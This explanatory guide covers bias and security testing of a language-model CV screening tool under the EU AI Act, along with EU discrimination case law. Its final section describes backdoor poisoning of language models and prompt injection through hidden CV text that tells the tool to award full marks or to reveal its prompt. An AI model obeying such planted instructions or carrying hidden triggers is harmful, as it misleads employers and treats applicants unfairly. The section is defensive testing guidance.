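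Test results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women when deciding whom to call, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. When Keita and colleagues asked five models for salary estimates, all five suggested higher salaries for men. These findings are compatible, since a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest lower pay for them. If the CV tool both shortlists applicants and suggests salaries, the company has to test both.

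The men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", so the salary gap is not purely an effect of names. Keita and colleagues then used identical wording in the men's and women's versions of 300 CVs. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it acted as a senior expert.

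Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.0 point. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested this model, but found no reliable gap in shortlisting across their five models combined. Their hiring test used only 12 basic CVs, compared with about 6,000 job advertisements in Gao and colleagues' study, so its results may not extend to other kinds of applicant.

The format of the test can matter as much as the applicant's group. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants, the first one listed gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race. The models always ranked applicants equal when their profiles were identical or differed only in a hobby. The CV company should therefore never put two versions of one CV in the same request. If the tool ranks several applicants at once, the company should also vary their order.

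### Realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this worked. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. The lead of Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11 with Mistral Small 24B, an open model. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given information about Meta. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

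*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job advertisements led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" put them at a disadvantage. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, reworded their instructions in two ways and found no effect on racial differences. Their prompts were minimal, however, so their mostly reassuring results are weak evidence about a tool that adds an employer's own material to the prompt.

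The CV company should test with real customers' job advertisements and settings, including some with very few places to fill. If employers can edit the prompt, the company must either test a wide range of edits or restrict what employers can change. Otherwise an employer could introduce a bias that was absent from every version the company tested.

A model's explanations do not reliably reveal unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Companies should still test explanations separately because recruiters read them. Keita and colleagues found that explanations for women used more words suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting leadership or initiative, but much of this difference came from adjectives the researchers had put into the CVs. A company that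 compares explanations should therefore use CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or gender.

### Conflicting results in health care

Medical software can also be high-risk, and audits of it have also produced conflicting results. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Differences in estimated pain were less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with the same White male patients receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A system can therefore treat groups equally and still be unsafe for all of them.

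In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) asked five models to list likely diagnoses for ten emergency patients, changing only the stated race. They found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3. They describe correcting for multiple comparisons only in a separate experiment, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A model that rates pain equally could also still rank diagnoses unequally, because these are different tasks.

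### What bias benchmarks can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. BBQ, one of the best-known benchmarks for bias, contains questions about people in short scenarios. Some scenarios do not give enough information to answer the question, and a model scores badly if it relies on a stereotype to answer anyway. Benchmarks are cheap to run and let a company compare many models before choosing one, but they test the model without the tool's prompt, CVs or decision rule.

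*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) presents a suite of benchmarks based on the AI Act. Three of them, including BBQ, test for bias, and two test for discrimination. One of the discrimination tests checks whether a model's guesses about people's income depend on their sex. Twelve models, now old, scored between 0.58 and 0.68 out of 1 on this part of the suite. None of the five benchmarks involves ranking job applicants. The suite averages its results, so a good score on one test can offset a bad one on another.

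A perfect score can mean that the test is too weak. All twelve models scored 1 for privacy because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them.

Scores also depend on layout. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same questions in 22 layouts. The layouts differed in how the answer options looked and whether the model gave its answer before its reasons. In the median case, layout explained 55% to 61% of the variation in BBQ scores. One model's score for sexual orientation moved from −0.145, a clear bias, to 0.005, almost none. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers also calculate BBQ scores in different ways and rarely check whether a model answers consistently when they repeat the same question.

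Newer test suites examine models' behaviour in more realistic tasks. Nachez, in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact*, reports on a benchmark that the foundation Aithos published in May 2026. According to Nachez, none of the twelve models fully met the requirements of the AI Act and data protection law, and some broke European rules in up to 93% of the cases studied. These results are a reason for caution when choosing a model, but they cannot show whether a particular CV tool complies, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to the whole system.

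If a model scores badly on a benchmark topic, the CV company should investigate that topic. A sudden change in score between model versions is a reason to test again. A good score cannot replace the matched-input test, let alone the comparison of real applicants.

### What the supplier has to disclose

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to find out what evidence the provider of a recruitment tool needs. Their toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions. Many of the questions are hard to answer if another company trained the model and keeps its details secret.

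The Act has two lists of information about general-purpose models. Annex XI is for the AI Office and national authorities, and Annex XII is for companies that build on the model. Annex XI includes everything in Annex XII and more.

| What the CV company needs to know | What it is entitled to under Annex XII | What it can request in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from and whom they represent | A general description of the data and their origin | Languages and countries covered, and known gaps |
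| How the laboratory trained the model and why it made its main choices | A general description; the details go to authorities | A summary of the steps taken to reduce bias |
| How the model performed in bias tests | No test results; these go to authorities | Results by group and language, with the prompts used |

The Commission's code of practice for model providers includes a standard documentation form, but the code is voluntary and largely follows the same two lists. Punzi and colleagues conclude that it does not close the gap. An open model allows more technical tests, such as measuring which parts of a CV affect the score, but its training data may still be secret. COMPL-AI could not assess the training data of any of the twelve models it examined, although nine were open.

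Article 10 may not require anyone to examine the laboratory's training data for bias. If developers do not use techniques that involve training a model, Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to testing data, according to the official text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Punzi and colleagues assume a provider that uses the language model without further training, and their questions on Article 10 mainly concern testing data. On this reading, the CV company does not have to examine the laboratory's training data. The laboratory does not have to either, because its model is not itself a high-risk system. However, a tool that contains a trained model arguably does use techniques that involve training. If the narrower reading is correct, the company's tests of its own tool are the main protection against bias from the model's training.

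Article 25(4) is meant to close the information gap. The 2026 amendment explicitly names suppliers of an "AI model". From December 2027, the laboratory and the company will have to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the company needs for the CV tool to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

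The paragraph does not list what the laboratory must hand over. The more detailed list in Article 25(2) applies only when someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one. A large laboratory can therefore offer a small customer very little and cite trade secrets. The customer's best argument is that the agreement must enable the customer to comply "fully", so a contract that leaves it unable to complete its technical documentation does not meet that requirement. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms, but Punzi and colleagues note that the Office has not yet published any.

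The CV company should negotiate with the laboratory before it builds the tool, while it can still choose another model. Besides the items in the table, it should ask for a written statement on whether the model is suitable for recruitment, permission to run bias tests and publish the results, and notice of any update, since an update can invalidate earlier tests. If the laboratory refuses, the company cannot use the lack of information as an excuse for not testing.

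## Judging whether a difference is unlawful and correcting it

In the CV company's invented test, the tool shortlisted 70% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men. The company has to judge whether this difference breaks discrimination law and find a way to reduce it. The AI Act sets no limit on such gaps, so whether the difference is lawful depends on the EU's equal treatment directives, the national laws that implement them and the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

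### Grounds and fields

The directives protect different characteristics in different areas of life.

| Ground | Work and vocational training | Goods and services | Social protection | General education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Statutory social security | No |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

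Recruitment falls under the first column, so all six characteristics are protected. A lender whose credit score disadvantages older people breaks none of these directives, but national law may still forbid the practice.

National laws often prohibit discrimination on more grounds than the EU directives do. The *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, describes a university that accepted applications for a part-time lecturing post only from people above a minimum income. The Défenseur treated this as discrimination based on economic vulnerability, which the EU directives do not cover, and the university dropped the condition on its recommendation. A company that sells a CV tool across the EU therefore needs to check the law in each country.

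### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. *Recruiter of computer?*, by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, gives the example of an algorithm that selects people directly on such a characteristic. The discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. If a tool lowers an applicant's score because her first name is a woman's, that is direct discrimination even if its developers never noticed.

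Marking down career breaks is a typical case of indirect discrimination, because the rule looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage. The practice is unlawful only if the organisation cannot justify it.

Direct and indirect discrimination are sometimes hard to tell apart. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, because only women can be pregnant. A tool that penalised the words "maternity leave" would probably be treated as discriminating directly, and one that penalised any gap between jobs as discriminating indirectly. The distinction matters because an organisation can defend direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, which include genuine occupational requirements, some proportionate differences by age, and positive action for disadvantaged groups.

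### From presumption to justification

A rejected applicant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the employer, who has to show that there was no discrimination.

Both statistics and an employer's secrecy can help to establish a presumption of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women showed that they earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a company rejected a software developer twice without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could help to establish the presumption. Both rulings make it harder for an employer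 to defend a CV tool if it cannot explain how the tool scores people.

Weak pieces of evidence can also make a stronger case together. The Défenseur des droits reports that France's highest civil court, in a group action by a French trade union, required judges to assess the evidence of discrimination as a whole instead of item by item.

The employer usually has to answer the claim, even if the fault is in software it bought. The Dutch institute tells employers that they are responsible when an algorithm leads to unlawful discrimination. The Défenseur des droits took a similar view of a property manager that refused to let a flat to a disabled woman. The manager was applying an insurer's rule that counted a disability pension only as supplementary income, although her pension was high enough to pay the rent. The Défenseur found that the manager had discriminated directly, because it should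 not have applied an unlawful rule, and recommended that the insurer revise the rule.

If the case concerns indirect discrimination, the employer can try to justify the practice. Suppose it defends the penalty for career breaks:

1. It needs a legitimate aim, such as finding people whose skills are up to date.
2. The penalty must be an appropriate means, so there should be evidence that people with breaks actually perform worse in these jobs.
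3. The penalty must be necessary. If a short skills test would identify the same people with less harm to women, the defence fails.

Most employers could pass the first step. The second and third require evidence that may be available only from the provider, so employers have good reason to ask for it before buying the tool.

### Why no metric settles the question

Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes the Act's rules for high-risk systems as combining traditional non-discrimination law with concepts of fairness from machine learning. The two fit together imperfectly because fairness metrics compare the results of groups and do not measure whether there was a good enough reason for a particular practice. A court examines that reason as well as how the practice affected people.

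A tool can pass a bias test and still break the law. In a hypothetical example, a company's matched-input test found that a woman's name lowered the shortlisting rate by 3 percentage points. That is within the 5-point tolerance in the company's risk register, but discrimination law has no such tolerance for a difference caused by sex alone.

A practice can also be unlawful even when equal shares of qualified women and men reach the shortlist. Suppose the tool penalises career breaks but offsets the effect by rewarding a writing style more common among women. A woman who took two years off and writes like most men still loses out because of the career-break penalty. In *Barber* (1990), the Court required equal pay for each element of a pay package, not just overall, and it might well take the same approach to the elements of a score.

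Group averages do not measure compliance with some duties. Employers have to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants, such as accepting a CV in another format. An employer that refuses such accommodation to one blind applicant may break the law even if its tool shortlists disabled people at the same rate as everybody else.

A difference that fails a bias test can also be lawful. If a job requires fluent Greek, people who grew up abroad will probably have a much lower selection rate, but the employer can justify the requirement if the work really depends on it. A failed bias test is a reason to investigate the cause, and whether the difference is lawful depends largely on what the company finds.

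### Facebook's job advertisements

Two equality bodies have applied this reasoning to Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements. In 2022 and 2023, Global Witness placed advertisements for real vacancies without targeting either sex, and recorded who saw them. It did this in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that across these countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

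Meta's defence is that its system looks for the people most interested in each advertisement. A Facebook spokesperson had already given this answer when Global Witness complained to British regulators. Napolitano reports that Meta told the French regulator this was like a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine and not in a gardening one. Meta also pointed out that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This is true but does not answer the complaint, which was about how Facebook's own algorithm chose the audience for untargeted advertisements.

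The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on 18 February 2025. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, an account by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the Institute's reasoning. Showing job advertisements on the platform is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so the ban on sex discrimination applies. The Global Witness research was enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

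Meta admitted that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. According to the ruling, which Dotto quotes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the company did not refute that this input "can promote stereotyping via the algorithm". The shift in the burden of proof probably decided the case, because Global Witness had only a handful of advertisements and pooled results from six countries, while Meta had the data to show what was driving the pattern.

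France's Défenseur des droits followed on 10 October 2025. According to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the Défenseur found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. The quoted wording is close to the definition of direct discrimination, a finding that would have left Meta with hardly any defence. The Défenseur gave Meta three months to make its display of job advertisements non-discriminatory. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* describes the measures as a recommendation.

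Neither decision is legally binding. Dotto reports that a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. If someone ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order them to act by a deadline, and can then publish a report naming them.

On these accounts, neither body chose a fairness metric or a threshold, and the gaps were so large that the choice hardly mattered. It would matter more for a 10-point gap. The duty to monitor is especially important for the CV company, because a company that never looks for bias has no evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination. The Institute had already been strict about suspicion alone in the Breeze case. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute found the dating app justified in suspecting its own algorithm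 of discriminating against dark-skinned users, and concluded that the app therefore had to prevent this.

### The Dutch student grant checks

The audit of Dutch student grants mentioned earlier concerned DUO, the government agency that pays them. For about a decade, until 2023, DUO used an algorithm to help staff choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. The algorithm gave students a higher risk score if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. Investigations included home visits.

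The algorithm did not use ethnic origin, but investigators still checked students with a migration background more often. The Dutch data protection authority found the approach discriminatory and illegal, a ruling Napolitano cites among other European cases. The responsible minister apologised in 2024, and the government later set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

DUO had a legitimate aim, because preventing fraud protects public money, but it could not justify its means. It had no proper evidence that its three criteria identified fraud well enough to justify the difference in treatment. It is plausible that a student with a room two streets from home really lives with their parents, but plausibility alone does not justify ten years of investigation.

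Records of past fraud would not have supplied that evidence, because uneven checking distorts them. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 students and 2% of each group cheat. If the agency checks 20% of one group and 5% of the other, it will catch about 40 cheats in the first and 10 in the second. Its records will then make the first group appear to cheat four times as much. Checking a random sample of all students would avoid this error.

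### Where to make a correction

A company can correct a bias in the data, in the model, in the decision threshold or in the procedure around the tool.

| Where | Example for the CV tool | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Give qualified women with career breaks more weight in training | The gap may return with new applicants or move to another group |
| Model | Remove the career-break feature, or penalise gaps between groups during training | Other features may reveal the same thing, or accuracy may fall |
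| Threshold | Lower the score needed for the shortlist, for everybody | More unqualified people get through, and much of the gap may remain |
| Procedure | Ask a recruiter to read borderline rejections without seeing the score | Recruiters have biases too, and may skip the check when busy |

Where to correct a difference depends on its cause. If the model learned a prejudice from past hiring decisions, the company should correct the training labels taken from those decisions. If the scores are fair but recruiters override them in favour of men, retraining the model won't correct the difference.

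Removing a feature often doesn't fully remove its influence, because the model may be able to infer it from other features. For example, a model can roughly infer a career break from an applicant's graduation date and years of work. The company can check for this by trying to predict career breaks from the remaining features. If the predictions are accurate, the model may still be penalising career breaks.

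Lowering the threshold for everyone is simple and legally safe, but it can admit many unqualified people while narrowing the gap only slightly. For example, it might raise the share of applicants shortlisted from 70% to 80% among qualified women, from 80% to 88% among qualified men, and from 10% to 18% among unqualified people. With the numbers in the earlier test, the shortlist would gain 62 qualified people and 104 unqualified ones, and the gap between qualified women and men would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8.

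### Separate thresholds for each group

Setting a lower threshold for women can close the rest of the gap, but it is direct discrimination unless an exception applies. Suppose men need a score of 60 and women need 55, and the company adjusts the second number until the two true positive rates match. The tool then rejects a man with 57 points and shortlists a woman with the same score, and the only reason is their sex.

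The most likely exception is positive action, which the Court of Justice has interpreted narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule under which a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex could get a post.

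The Court's ruling in *Badeck* (2000) is more helpful to the CV company. It accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. The company could argue that a place on a shortlist, like an interview, gives a candidate only a chance at the job. But the German rule came from public-sector legislation explicitly aimed at equality, and it covered women who met the stated requirements. A private company that quietly changes a number in its software has much less legal support, and the argument fails in fields where women are not under-represented.

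There is a serious argument that a lower threshold for women only corrects a faulty measurement. If the tool underestimates women by 5 points on average, a woman who scores 57 is typically as well qualified as a man who scores 62, and a single threshold can treat them differently. But the lower threshold applies to every woman, including those whose scores were accurate, and does not help men whom the tool underestimated for the same reason, such as fathers who took parental leave. The Court has also been unwilling to accept different treatment based on generalisations about the sexes, even accurate ones. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers set different premiums for women and men based on actuarial data.

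The deletion rule in Article 4a creates a further obstacle for ethnic origin, disability and other special-category data. For example, a separate threshold for an ethnic group would require every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the tool is in use. It is usually better to fix whatever makes the scores wrong, so that the tool can assess applicants without data on their group. Using group data during training is less risky than using them in each decision, although the Court has not ruled on either.

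### Removing the career-break penalty

Suppose the CV company finds that the penalty for career breaks causes most of the gap. It removes the career-break feature, confirms that the model cannot easily reconstruct it, retrains the model and repeats the test on the same 700 qualified applicants.

| | Women (300 qualified) | Men (400 qualified) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 210 shortlisted (70%) | 320 shortlisted (80%) | 10 points |
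| After | 234 shortlisted (78%) | 316 shortlisted (79%) | 1 point |

The tool now finds 24 more qualified women and 4 fewer qualified men. This also makes the old version harder to defend legally, because the penalty was hardly necessary if the tool finds more qualified people without it. An employer that keeps using the old version after the provider releases the new one will struggle to justify doing so.

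The new result does not yet show that the tool meets the 5-point tolerance. The margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 300 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 400) = 0.062

The true gap could plausibly range from about 7 points against women to 5 points against men. The company needs about 800 qualified applicants in each group to reduce the margin of error to 4 points.

Even then, the tool might fail by chance. With a margin of 4 points, it passes only if the measured gap is no more than 1 point in either direction. If the true gap is exactly 1 point, the measured gap will fall outside that range about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 1,700 qualified people per group.

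The company should also use new applicants for the final test. It chose this correction based on the 700 CVs, so they are no longer an independent check. The problem gets worse with each attempt. Suppose the company tries ten corrections, each with a true gap of 6 points, and reports the one with the smallest measured gap. If the errors were independent, that gap would be only about 1 point. In practice the effect is smaller, because the company tests the same people each time and the errors overlap, but the tool still looks fairer than it is. The company can compare corrections on its validation data as often as it likes, but should then test the best one once, on CVs that nobody has used before.

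The second test should also cover the other groups in the bias profile. Removing the penalty might help older women but hurt younger men, or change nothing for disabled applicants whose breaks were due to illness.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam took more care than most public bodies and still ran into this problem. The city developed a system called Smart Check to identify welfare applications for caseworkers to investigate further. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their findings on the project in June 2025. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and the developers excluded nationality, sex and age.

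In tests before launch, the model nevertheless wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, the first kind of correction in the table above, and the difference between nationalities almost disappeared. The city then tried the system on real applications for about three months in 2023.

The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project because it could not justify the risk to applicants for a system with no clear benefit. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start.

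One likely reason for the reversal is that the training data came from past investigations, so they covered people caseworkers had already found suspicious rather than all applicants. A correction tuned to those people may not work for everyone who applies. The CV company faces the same risk if it tests its tool only on applicants to its existing customers and then sells it to a different industry.

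Smart Check is a reason to try a corrected system on a limited scale before full release, and to decide in advance which results would end the trial. One pilot cannot prove that fair welfare algorithms are impossible, though some people see it as proof. Amsterdam stopped the project after spending years and a good deal of money on it, whereas DUO's algorithm ran for about a decade.

### What equality bodies can obtain

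An equality body investigating the CV tool can ask to see the company's bias tests. Article 77 of the AI Act gives this power to national public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The 2026 amendment changed how the power works. Equinet's guide for equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), covers their powers under the original text, so readers should check it against the amended version.

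Under the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the equality body asks the market surveillance authority for information or documentation created or maintained under the Act. The body must need the material to do its job, and the request must fall within its jurisdiction. If the authority does not have the material, which is likely for a tool that the provider assessed itself, the authority must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality body is entitled to receive everything electronically, in accessible language and a machine-readable format.

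Going through another authority adds a step, and the Act sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". But the equality body can rely on an authority that has stronger powers over technology companies and may understand the documents better. The two must also help each other and exchange information. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, Article 77(3), which the amendment left unchanged, lets the equality body ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

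Equality bodies keep their powers under national law alongside Article 77. France's Défenseur des droits can already demand information from private companies, so it can still go directly to the provider. It is less clear how Article 77 applies to systems that the AI Office supervises, because the article mentions only market surveillance authorities. A rejected applicant cannot use Article 77, but can complain to an equality body and suggest what it should ask for.

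A useful request would cover the risk register, the bias profile, the results for each group with their margins of error, the corrections the company tried and rejected, and the dates of each. The raw data may be unavailable. If the company tested for ethnic bias under Article 4a, it will have had to delete the applicants' ethnic data, so nobody can repeat the calculation. Before deleting anything, the company should save the totals for each group and the code that produced them, and have someone outside the product team verify the result. The same records will help an employer rebut a presumption of discrimination and help the provider decide whether a confirmed case is a serious incident it must report.

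## Testing for security vulnerabilities

Bias tests usually don't account for deliberate manipulation of the CV tool. For example, an applicant may hide text in a CV to raise its score, and somebody who can alter the training data could make the tool reject people it should shortlist. Article 15 of the AI Act therefore requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

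### Robustness and cybersecurity

*Article 15*, as presented on the European Commission's page, covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, including feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

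Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) show that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance. The paragraphs differ in the cause of the disruption they cover. If the CV tool misreads a two-column layout and gives an honest applicant a low score, that is a robustness problem. It is a cybersecurity problem when an applicant designs a layout to get a high score, even if the same faulty file reader causes both errors.

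Robustness and security need different tests. For robustness, the company can measure how often the tool fails on a realistic sample of CVs. If one layout in 10,000 causes an error, few honest applicants will be affected. But an attacker who knows about that layout can use it every time, so a security test has to look for the worst case as well as the average.

Nolte and colleagues also find gaps in the law. Article 15 applies to AI systems, but several of the attacks it lists target the model within the system, and it is unclear how far a test of the model counts as evidence about the whole system. It is also unclear what "model flaws", one of the listed threats, means. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection but does not mention robustness.

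The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity. The CV company therefore has to set its own level of security and justify it.

Who counts as an unauthorised third party is also debatable, because applicants have permission to upload CVs and recruiters have logins. The safer reading is that permission to use the tool does not include permission to manipulate it. A company employee who corrupts the training data may not be a third party, but the risk still belongs in the Article 9 risk register.

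### The threats named in Article 15(5)

Providers must take measures against five threats "where appropriate". The examples in this table are invented.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Possible effect on the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data from which a model learns | The tool learns to mark down graduates of one university |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component, such as a pre-trained model | The tool works normally until a CV contains a particular phrase |
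| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Designs an input that makes the model err | A weak CV gets a high score |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the training data, the model or its instructions | A competitor learns the scoring rules, or an applicant's data leak |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model's design or settings | The model follows instructions written by an applicant |

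An attacker can poison a model by controlling only a small amount of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so subtler changes may be harder to achieve.

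The other four threats in this list are attacks, but a model flaw is a weakness that exists before anyone attacks. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, does not fully resolve this mismatch. The sample published by iTeh Standards defines a model flaw as a weakness that somebody exploits, but adds in a note that flaws exist independently of external attacks. A provider should record a flaw when it finds one, even without evidence that anyone has exploited it.

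### Where prompt injection belongs

In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. The draft standard distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker gives the system instructions directly, from indirect injection, in which the attacker places them in material that the system processes later. A CV containing an instruction to award full marks is closer to indirect injection, because the company's prompt presents the CV as a document to assess.

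Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection. If the attacker wants a better score, the injection fits best under adversarial examples and model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An injection used to reveal the company's prompt or another applicant's data is a confidentiality attack. Both exploit a flaw in the model, which does not reliably separate the text it should assess from the instructions it should follow.

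The draft's definitions complicate this classification. They limit adversarial examples to inputs with a "small perturbation", and a whole hidden paragraph may be too large to qualify, but they set no such limit for model evasion. They also extend data poisoning to data that a system retrieves while in use, whereas the Act refers only to the training data set. If the CV tool looked up an applicant's website, instructions planted there could count as data poisoning under the draft.

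How a provider categorises prompt injection has little effect on its duty to address it. The Act does not name prompt injection, but a provider still cannot leave it out, because the general requirement to resist manipulation comes before the list, and the list states what measures must "include". The provider should choose one category and use it consistently, so that its records do not count the same weakness twice.

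### Planning and running the test

The company starts by listing what it needs to protect. For the CV tool, this includes the training data, the model, the prompt, applicants' files, the scores and the logs. Any ethnic or health data collected for a bias test under Article 4a also belong on the list, because a leak could harm the people the test was meant to protect.

It then considers who might attack and why: applicants to get interviews, competitors to learn the scoring method, or a disgruntled recruiter to damage an employer. Applicants are probably the most numerous and have the least access. A recruiter can see scores and change settings, so even one hostile recruiter could do more damage than they could.

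Next, the company maps every point where outsiders can put something into the system or get something out. It can then choose a test and a tolerance for each, as in this hypothetical plan.

| Point of entry | Likely attacker | Test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV upload | Applicant | Score 300 CVs with and without hidden text | No CV gains a place on the shortlist |
| Job advertisement and settings | Recruiter, or somebody with a stolen login | Try to reach another employer's records | No access to any record |
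| Recruiters' ratings, if used for retraining | Somebody who controls several accounts | Add marked false ratings to a separate copy of the data | Checks catch at least 95%, and no group's true positive rate falls by more than 1 point |
| Model updates from the AI laboratory | Somebody who has tampered with the model | Confirm the source and repeat the security and bias tests | No unexplained change in results |
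| Scores and explanations | Applicant or competitor | Add invented personal records and look for them in outputs | No invented record appears |

The company should fix these tolerances before testing, as Article 9(8) requires, and run the attacks on a separate copy of the tool so they cannot affect real applicants. It should test the complete tool, because a CV passes through a file reader, a filter, the prompt, the model and the shortlisting rule before a recruiter sees the result. The laboratory may have shown that its model resists injected instructions, but it could not have discovered from that test that the company's file reader picks up text that is invisible on the page. A model that fails in isolation may also be safe enough inside a tool that removes such text first.

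Buscemi and colleagues take a similar view in their list of ways to verify compliance. The only method they list for testing resistance to attacks is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They apply it to the final product and the organisation's processes, but not to the model alone. For reliability, they list stress tests, checks for changes in the data, deliberately introduced faults and backup components.

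For every attempt, the company records the input, the tool's version, the settings, the result and what the tester knew. It needs to restrict access to records of successful attempts, since the details could help a real attacker.

The order of measures in Article 9(5) also applies to security fixes. Making the tool score only text that a human can see prevents attacks that use hidden text. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is weaker because applicants can change their wording, and a warning to recruiters is weaker still because they cannot see hidden text. After a fix, the company repeats the successful attack, tries variations on it and reruns the accuracy and bias tests.

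### What 300 failed attacks establish

The register's test of 300 CVs can put the success rate of hidden text below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that none of them gains a place. For *n* independent attempts of the same kind without a success, the general formula is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Getting the limit below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts. But 300 tests can give a company much less evidence than this formula suggests.

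| What the company tested | Attempts that count | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 varied CVs that the tool would otherwise reject | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 CVs, 100 of which were already on the shortlist | 200 | 1.5% |
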